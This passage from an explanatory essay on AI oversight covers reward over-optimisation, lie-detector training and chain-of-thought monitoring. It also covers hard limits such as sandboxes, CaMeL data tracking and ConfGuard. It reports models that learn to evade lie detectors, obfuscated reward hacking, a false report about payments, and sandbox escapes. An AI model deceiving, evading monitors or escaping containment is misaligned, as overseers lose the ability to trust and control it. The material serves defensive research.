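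How likely this is depends on the main model's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability grows with the computing power available to search for the helper's mistakes and with information about the helper. That information may be limited to roughly what kind of test to expect, or the model may be able to query the helper or even read its weights. The incentive is strongest when the helper's score determines the reward, and weak when the training objective has little to do with the helper's output. The essay rates five kinds of method on these two factors, using subjective judgement rather than measurement.

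| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

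Imitation is safer because training rewards the model only for matching examples, and the closest thing to an exploit is memorising them. But imitation only reaches roughly human ability. To go further, builders could let the model divide a hard question among copies of itself and train a new model on the combined answers. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies' weaknesses, since it has a reason to avoid questions they would get wrong. But its ability to exploit them is high, because it may know its own weaknesses and one bad answer could spread to every step that depends on it.

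An auditing tool that only tests the finished model provides no training signal. But if the builders abandon or adjust the training runs it flags, they still apply some optimisation pressure, because the runs they keep include any whose faults the tool missed.

The essay estimates a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. It therefore favours research on training methods that still work when the helpers are exploitable.

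### How true reward rises and then falls

An exploitable overseer can still be useful if training stops early enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how early. The experiments would have needed an enormous number of human ratings, so the OpenAI researchers replaced the human with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of the results. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which represented true reward.

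They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model's weights. For both methods they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

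Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. The quantity under the root, the KL divergence, is zero if nothing has changed and grows as optimisation favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. True reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

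The coefficient $\alpha$ mostly reflects the early gains and $\beta$ the losses from over-optimisation. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

For example, in best-of-n sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where it equals 1. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d = 2$ corresponds to about 150 samples. At $d = 4$, true reward is back to zero, and the chosen answer is on average no better than the model's first answer. Reaching $d = 4$ would take about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, where true reward in this example has fallen to about 0.66. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a builder who watches only that score would not notice the decline.

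The logarithm in the second formula makes the decline more gradual. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n sampling loses all its gains at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The distances aren't comparable between the methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement.

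Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher true reward, although the proxies were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. An optimised model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but true reward peaked at nearly the same distance for both.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may continue to reward length even after extra length stops helping. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, which theirs were not.

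Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *SecAlign* used against injections, has the same problem even though it needs no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

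The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how true reward depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If people have compared $M$ pairs of answers and the KL divergence may not exceed a budget $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much answers vary in true quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. While $K$ is the smaller term, more optimisation can help, and the limit grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, which is the distance $d$ in the earlier curves. Once $K$ passes the second term, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. To double it, a builder with a thousand comparisons would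 need a trillion.

The bound holds for any method of using the comparisons, but it assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, so the experiments matter more than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and recorded the highest true reward that each proxy could support. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. The exact formula for that proxy is therefore less certain than the finding that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns.

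Their theory also helps explain why true reward falls. In their mathematical model, an ideal proxy gives each answer its expected true quality, given the data. Optimising against such a proxy never lowers average true reward, which levels off. True reward therefore falls only if the proxy scores some answers higher than its data justifies. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier researchers reduced the damage by making the scores pessimistic or by combining several reward models. Combining models helps less if they share the same mistakes, as networks often do.

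### Training against a lie detector

These experiments measure the general quality of an answer. For oversight, it matters more whether training makes a model honest or only teaches it to pass the check. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a finance chief asks a company's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The assistant's instructions mention that it recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this and the lie denies it.

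Cundy and Gleave trained the detector, a simple probe on the hidden states in the middle of the network, on a small set of correctly labelled answers. In their setup, an expensive reviewer who recognises lies judges the answers the detector flags, and a cheap reviewer who prefers a convincing lie to the truth judges the rest. They simulated both reviewers by giving an undetected lie a score of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and converting the scores into preferences. The simulated reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth about 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model, usually one with 8 billion parameters.

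The highest possible score under this scheme goes to a model that tells only lies the detector misses. Lying indiscriminately pays much less. If the detector catches a share $q$ of lies, an average lie earns

$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q,$$

which exceeds the 1 for telling the truth only if $q$ is below one third. With a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, an average lie would have earned about 0.29. Yet the model that Cundy and Gleave trained against this detector lied in 93% of its answers, because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers. The change was abrupt, and below a detection rate of about 70% to 75% the models became overwhelmingly deceptive.

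These results come from a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces the highest-scoring ones. The model therefore gets feedback on its own lies and can learn which ones go undetected. DPO uses only the prepared pairs of answers, and models trained with it lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

The third influence was a KL divergence penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. With a detection rate near 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, but almost none were when it was strong. With a detection rate near 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty kept the models close to honest behaviour because they had already learned to be honest before the experiment began, so it wouldn't help a model that started out dishonest.

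A detection rate of 95% was enough even though an undetected lie still earned the highest score. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the data, which contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn that they scored well, so honesty depended partly on the reward model not learning this. When they substituted a more powerful reward model that had learned from the true scores, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. This result led the researchers to worry that the method might fail for larger models, which learn more from fewer examples.

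A follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026), found the opposite trend. It repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and let every model move the same distance from its starting point. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's. They also became rarer with size among Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The trend was clear at detection rates of at least 80% and noisier below that.

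Even the best result, in which 14% of answers were undetected lies, is not especially reassuring. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies, that figure would have been at most 1%, which suggests that the trained model's lies were much harder to catch than those in the dataset. The true figure may be lower than 14%, because GPT-4o decided which answers were lies and may have labelled some honest answers as lies. In the earlier study, GPT-4o agreed with people 91% of the time.

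False alarms were the larger practical problem, because a company saves little money if its detector sends half of all honest answers to an expensive reviewer. At a detection rate of 90%, the ordinary detector flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the researchers trained the detector on other datasets of lies and truths, it flagged between 3.7% and 14% of the Llama model's truthful answers and between 43% and 67% of the Qwen model's. It also did badly when it had learned from other models' text and then judged the trained model's own answers.

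Builders can remove the expensive reviewer and reject every flagged answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that when false alarms were rare, this worked about as well as keeping the reviewer. If false alarms were common, it would also punish many honest answers.

The lies in both studies contradict something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could easily find them. The assistant's false report about 400 payments is harder to detect, because the evidence against it is in the bank's records rather than in the report. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they didn't test models that reason in writing before they answer.

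In both studies, the detector only decided which reviewer judged an answer. Developers could instead subtract its score directly from the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which subtracting a probe's score this way taught models to evade it, unless the penalty for being flagged or for moving away from the starting model was strong enough.

### Keeping reasoning away from graders

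Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it can sometimes detect plans to cheat on a task. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised such plans during training. According to Cundy and Gleave, the chains of thought changed so that they no longer triggered the monitor, a result known as obfuscated reward hacking.

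OpenAI's policy is therefore to keep chains of thought from the automated graders that score its models during reinforcement learning. If a grader rewarded reasoning for looking well-behaved, a model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving, and OpenAI would lose one of its better ways of noticing misbehaviour.

The policy is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for its recent models, and presented evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

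Hiding the reasoning from the grader preserves a separate source of evidence that training hasn't rewarded for looking good, but the grader is still just as easy to fool with the final answer. Cundy and Gleave similarly recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training when using lie detectors, and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the others.

### Can fresh human feedback correct the exploits?

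Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to FAR.AI's argument in online discussions of the essay. In his view, a weak reward model makes ordinary training with human feedback less efficient, but doesn't make it fail. When the main model finds an answer that the reward model scores too highly, people soon see that answer and rate it badly. The builders then update the reward model, and the exploit stops working. Training may find another exploit, but people will correct that one too.

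On this account, the reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model currently gives, not every possible input, until the next batch of human ratings arrives. A less robust reward model needs more frequent ratings, but Greenblatt saw no sign that this was becoming a serious problem, since larger models seemed to learn more from each rating. He also expected an exploited reward model to produce useless answers more often than dangerous ones, which would give companies a commercial reason to fix it. He applied a similar argument to debate and related methods.

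The curves from 2022 give this objection some support. Suppose builders divide the training into $k$ rounds, retrain the reward model on fresh ratings before each, and let the main model move a distance $d/k$ per round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate a final true reward of

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

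For a fixed total distance $d$, collecting fresh feedback over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from 50 to 100. Builders can also use the extra rounds to train further. If they stop each round at its peak, ten rounds yield ten times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when there are too many rounds, but regular correction could still keep an exploitable reward model useful for a long time.

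Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted much of this for the ordinary case, in which people can recognise a bad answer, but replied that the loss of efficiency could still be enormous. The number of ratings needed might grow only linearly with the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct nearly every exploit separately. Adversarial training follows the same cycle of attack and repair, and it has left models exploitable. Gleave saw no reason why human feedback, which would produce robustness only as a side effect, should do better.

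He also expected the demand for ratings to rise. Current training mostly brings out abilities a model already acquired from human text, which takes relatively little feedback. Training a model to surpass every human at a task would take much more reinforcement learning, and people might not be able to supply ratings quickly enough to correct the exploits. Meanwhile, training would reward the model for fooling its overseer. Gleave wasn't sure whether later corrections would remove the tendency to deceive or make the model better at hiding it. Greenblatt thought that a period of such rewards would have little effect on how the model behaves elsewhere.

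To avoid rewarding exploits at all, Gleave suggested training a model against the current reward model, collecting ratings of the result, and then resetting the model to its earlier version. The builders would retrain it with the corrected reward model and continue only when people approved of the outcome. He expected this to need many more ratings than ordinary training, though the number of extra ratings would show how much work the lack of robustness adds.

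Greenblatt's further suggestion that DPO should remove the concern for ordinary training now looks weaker, because models trained with DPO also over-optimise. They were, however, much less likely to learn to evade the lie detector. The diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues found don't settle the main disagreement either. Their theory assumes comparisons chosen in advance, whereas Greenblatt's argument depends on new ratings of whatever the model has just learned to do.

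The most important condition is that raters can recognise the exploit. Greenblatt granted that they must also withstand manipulation by the model, but regarded this as a separate problem. His argument seems right when a reward model overrates long answers, because readers soon notice the padding. When people can't judge the work unaided, their ratings may never correct the reward model. In the lie detector studies, for example, the cheap reviewer preferred undetected lies to the truth, so more of its ratings would have rewarded the lies more consistently.

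## Limits that do not depend on a model's judgement

A guard can stop an attack only if it recognises the attack, just as raters can correct a reward model only if they recognise a bad answer. A hard limit doesn't need this recognition, because ordinary software or hardware enforces it whatever a model decides. For example, a bank that refuses every transfer above 500 only has to compare two numbers, and the result is the same however persuasive the request was.

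### The reference monitor

A standard for judging such limits dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a malicious user who writes programs for the shared machine and looks for flaws in its operating system. Operating systems then had more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code could reach any part of memory. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate something so large, so he proposed moving access decisions into one small component, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read a file or use a device, the monitor checks whether the user running it has permission for that kind of access, and refuses if not.

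Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that every access pass through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary.

A learned guard can check every access, because the software around the network controls which accesses reach it. Builders often decide against this because each check takes time and costs money. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent read files without running the classifier.

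Protection against tampering is harder to assess. A builder can store the guard's weights where neither the main model nor its users can change them, which probably satisfies the requirement as Anderson meant it. But an attacker may not need to alter a guard that reads text, because adding one sentence to a request may change the guard's verdict. A program that checks requests against a list of permissions avoids this problem because it ignores any argument that accompanies a request.

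Learned guards clearly fail the requirement that a guard be small enough to verify. Even Llama Prompt Guard 2, one of the smaller guards available, has 86 million parameters. A linear probe on one layer is far smaller, with one weight for each number in the hidden state, but its output depends on hidden states that the main model computes, so verifying the probe would require verifying the main model as well.

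Making the guard network smaller would solve only part of the problem, because verification also requires a standard to check the guard against. An analyst can check Anderson's monitor against an exact statement of who may read which file, but nobody has an exact statement of which e-mails are manipulative.

Anderson described the monitor as a device for containing programs, not as a complete model of security. Somebody still has to decide who may do what, and the monitor enforces those permissions even when they are badly chosen.

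### Sandboxes and network restrictions

A sandbox applies this idea to an agent's commands. The operating system runs each command in a restricted process. If the command tries to open a file, the system checks whether the file is in a folder the user has made available. If it tries to contact another computer, the system blocks the connection or sends it through a program that compares the address with an approved list. Neither check depends on the agent's reasons. For the payments assistant, the builder could keep the bank password in a separate program that blocks large transfers and payments to unknown accounts, so the assistant can request a payment but can't make one itself.

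In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. In the chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code works on a programmer's machine, so Anthropic added a sandbox that allows changes only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. Because the agent can work freely within those limits, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cowork, a product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can reach only the folders the user has shared, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

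Anthropic chose stronger isolation for Cowork because its users are less likely to understand the commands they would have to approve. The same reasoning applies to most people who would use a payments assistant.

Anthropic puts containment first because model-level protection "will never be 100% effective". Training and classifiers change how often an agent tries something harmful, while containment limits how much damage it can do. An assistant that can spend at most 500 a day may still pay a fraudster, but the user won't lose their savings overnight.

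### When the harmful request comes from the user

A guard against steering looks for a difference between what the user wants and what the agent is about to do. If the user has asked for the harmful action, there is no difference to find. The user may be acting in bad faith, or may have pasted in a prompt from somebody they trusted, as happened in the exercise where Claude sent out a colleague's login credentials. Anthropic says a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

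Some guards can still be useful against users. A weapons classifier can block a request no matter who makes it, because the content is forbidden to everyone. But programmers have ordinary reasons to read credentials, copy files and contact outside servers, so a guard that blocked these actions would block much of their work. The request was harmful because of where the data went, and nothing in the conversation showed that the user would have objected.

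The theft would have failed, regardless of who asked for it, if the sandbox had kept the credentials out of the agent's reach or the network restrictions had blocked the connection to an unapproved address.

### Tracking where data came from

A sandbox is a coarse limit, because if it lets the payments assistant use the payment tool at all, an attacker can try to use the tool too, through a planted instruction. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, controls which data may go into which tool. It extends a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through an example with an e-mail assistant, and the payments assistant would operate in much the same way.

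A planning model receives only the user's request, never the contents of the mailbox, and writes a short program:

```
invoice = find_email("plumber", "this week")
amount, account = read(invoice, "amount due and account number")
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls another model, which reads the e-mail but cannot use tools and can only return values in a fixed format. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and anything the program derives from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

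Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards anything, and the planning model never reads the instruction, so it can't add one. A different planted instruction could still make the reading model return the wrong account number. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that Willison's original pattern had no defence against this. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the number came from an e-mail, so the policy can refuse the payment or ask the user.

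The plumber's real account number also came from an e-mail. Because the tags record where a value came from but not whether it is correct, the same policy blocks a legitimate payment unless the account is already on an approved list.

### What the tracking costs

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the tool-use benchmark described earlier. Researchers who later ran CaMeL themselves got much lower figures. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a test with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of an adapted version on all 97 tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policy checks off and then on. *SPA* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different design that also tracks data.

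| Source and comparison | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*: no defence, then CaMeL | 30.66%, then 0% | 63.54%, then 29.97% |
| *SecureClaw*: CaMeL only | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2: checks off, then on | 1 of 240, then 0 of 231 | 32 of 48, then 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5: checks off, then on | 4 of 382, then 0 of 357 | 34 of 48, then 18 of 48 |
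| *SPA*: tracking off, then on | 0.4%, then 0% | 53.0%, then 29.0% |

In all three papers that reran CaMeL, no attack succeeded with the checks on, but the agent completed fewer than four in ten ordinary tasks. The exact loss in completed tasks is uncertain because each paper proposes a rival design and the papers used different models and adaptations.

In Garby and colleagues' test, separating the planner from the reader provided nearly all the protection. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 needed a tool call or file access that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The policy checks stopped the few attacks that still succeeded, 5 in 622 runs, but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The benchmark probably understates the benefit of these checks, because it is older than CaMeL and its attacks weren't designed to defeat that system. An attacker who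 knew the design would stop trying to add steps and instead try to change values such as the account number, which only the tags protect.

Many tasks fail because they require what the policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. Garby and colleagues therefore let the planner declare, before the agent reads anything untrusted, that it will trust a particular value. Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can't stop this attack, because the user asked the agent to follow the file. Stopping it would require judging whether the new contents were suspicious.

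The tracking software also has to be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of the ways a program can reveal a secret. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the plan explicitly allows it. Their interpreter comes closer to meeting Anderson's third requirement than any learned guard does. The proof still depends on developers labelling every data source correctly and putting checks on all sensitive tools.

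CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It converts the plan into a diagram of all the orders in which the steps could run. A model checker then searches the whole diagram for a path that breaks a rule, such as never paying a new account before the user has confirmed it. If it finds one, it returns that path and the planner tries to repair the program. The diagram simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan. Like CaMeL, the method treats the user's prompt as trusted, so if the user pasted in a malicious prompt, it would plan the actions that prompt requested.

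Plans become unwieldy when the agent can't know in advance what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions for everything that might appear there. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that teams of agents complete substantially fewer tasks when each agent is protected separately, and generally somewhat fewer still when data is also tracked between them.

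These losses are partly deliberate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers from several companies and universities whose designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A company that only needs an assistant to pay known suppliers can accept this restriction more easily than one that wants a general helper.

### A simple controller that takes over

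Control engineers face a similar problem when a complicated controller performs well but nobody can verify it. In runtime assurance, they let this controller run a system such as an aircraft, but keep a simple, verified controller as a backup. A monitor decides before each command whether the backup should take over.

Let $x$ be the aircraft's current state, such as its height and speed, and let $f(x,u)$ be its state at the next check if it carries out command $u$. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The monitor passes the command if

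$$f(x,u) \in S,$$

and otherwise hands control to the backup. If the aircraft starts in $S$, it stays there. Each command the monitor passes leads to another state in $S$, and the backup by definition never leaves $S$. This holds whatever the complicated controller does, so nobody has to verify it. If wind makes the next state uncertain, every possible next state has to lie in $S$.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, and the backup can reduce that by 10 metres per second every second. The backup needs $50^2/(2 \times 10) = 125$ metres to level off. If the monitor checks once a second and the descent can't speed up in between, the aircraft can fall another 50 metres before the next check, so the backup has to take over whenever the height is below 175 metres. To set this limit, the engineers need to know the aircraft's braking ability but not why the main controller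 is diving.

An e-mail assistant is much harder to fit into this scheme, because nobody has an equation for how a reply will affect a business relationship, or a measured boundary around the safe states. A safe backup can also be hard to find. Doing nothing is usually safe for a payments assistant, apart from late fees, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could leave the database unusable.

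### Checking a decision against physics

The method is better suited to agents that make decisions about machines. ConfGuard protects a language model agent that schedules maintenance for jet engines and similar equipment. A neural network uses sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left. The agent reads this estimate and the equipment manuals, then decides whether to order maintenance. An attacker can plant text in a manual or slightly alter the sensor readings.

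ConfGuard compares each estimate of an engine's remaining life with that engine's recent history before the agent receives it. Remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If recent estimates imply that about 70 cycles remain, a sudden estimate of 110 or 20 is implausible, and ConfGuard refers the case to a person. A calibrated tolerance allows for ordinary errors in the estimates.

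After the agent chooses a maintenance action, ConfGuard checks it against a fixed rule based on the plausible range of remaining life. The rule requires immediate maintenance if the whole range is below 25 cycles, no maintenance if it is all above 60, and an inspection otherwise. In one example, the range is 42 to 98 cycles, and a planted bulletin persuades the agent to order an immediate replacement. The agent reports the remaining life truthfully, so a check on that number would find nothing wrong. ConfGuard rejects the order because the rule requires an inspection, and gives the agent one chance to correct it.

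Arunkumar and colleagues compared this with a permissions check, which allows only approved tools and flags details taken from retrieved text. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on simulated engine data and how often each defence referred an honest decision to a person.

| Defence | Planted text: urgency | Planted text: other details | Altered sensors | Honest decisions referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
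| Cautious prompt only | 29% | 18% | 54% | none |
| Permissions check | 29% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| ConfGuard | 0% | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

The permissions check stopped none of the attacks that altered sensors, because the agent was calling an approved tool with a number from an approved source. It did stop planted text that changed other details, such as a part number, while ConfGuard let most of that text through. The two checks work well together because each uses information that the other does not use.

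Arunkumar and colleagues count an attack on urgency as successful if it makes the agent disagree with the rule. ConfGuard rejects every such disagreement, so the 0% success rate shows that the software worked as designed, but not that the rule always makes the right decision.

The history check raised fewer false alarms over the engines' whole recorded histories, referring 2.7% of 10,196 honest readings, below its target of 5%. The 8% in the table comes from later in the engines' lives, when the estimates are noisier. The method guarantees that the expected share of false alarms stays below the target if the calibration engines resemble those in use and there are enough of them (at least 19 for a target of 5%).

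The advantage of a physical limit is clearer against an adaptive attacker. A statistical detector that flags unusual sensor readings stopped all the harmful effects of a fixed attack, but when the attacker took the detector into account, 50.4% of readings from healthy engines could trigger needless maintenance. With the history check, the figure was 4.6%. A healthy engine's estimate has to fall a long way before it triggers maintenance, and the check limits how far it can fall in one step.

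But an attacker can take many small steps, each of which becomes part of the history that ConfGuard uses for its next comparison. Under idealised assumptions that favour the attacker, this worked on 63.8% of readings from healthy engines. An attacker seeking only to disrupt the work could force ConfGuard to refer 96.1% of cases to people. With the fixed rule but no history check, altered sensors succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% with no check at all, because the agent had sometimes hedged by ordering an inspection and the rule made it act on the false estimate instead.

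### What hard limits cannot do

A hard limit doesn't assess the quality of an agent's work. The assistant that reported 400 matching payments after checking 260 broke no rule about files, networks or accounts, so a sandbox that let it write a true report would also let it write the false one. Similarly, an agent in Cowork's virtual machine can't reach the rest of the computer, but it can still ruin the documents the user shared with it.

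Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud, so he is nervous about designs that ask ordinary users to think about policies. If the software asks the user whenever a rule is too strict, a person's judgement again decides the difficult cases. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, so a limit that users can waive may not be very firm.

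Isolation also has drawbacks. Companies complained that Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software they use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect its records afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only the agent's code execution inside.

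Hard limits also fail. Outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In Cowork, the network restrictions correctly allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs, but an attacker could use a function of that service to get files out. Allowing contact with a service in effect allows the use of everything it offers. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose credentials a request carries as well as where it is going.

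The standard isolation software worked in both products, and the parts that failed were ones Anthropic had written. The company concludes that builders should prefer components that have survived years of attack. This is sensible, but it relies on a track record rather than the proof Anderson wanted. The operating systems beneath today's sandboxes are far larger than the ones he thought nobody could validate.

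That track record also comes mostly from human attackers, and a capable agent may search for gaps differently. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, though nobody had asked them to escape. Other agents also left their test environments in 2026. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer careless mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

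A failed limit is at least easier to repair than a failed learned guard. Engineers can usually trace an escape to a particular permission or line of code, change it, and test that the same route is closed. When a learned guard misses an attack, its builders can train it on that example, but they can't be sure a reworded version won't get through. Even after engineers close one route around a limit, others may remain, and an agent that works for days has plenty of time to look for them.
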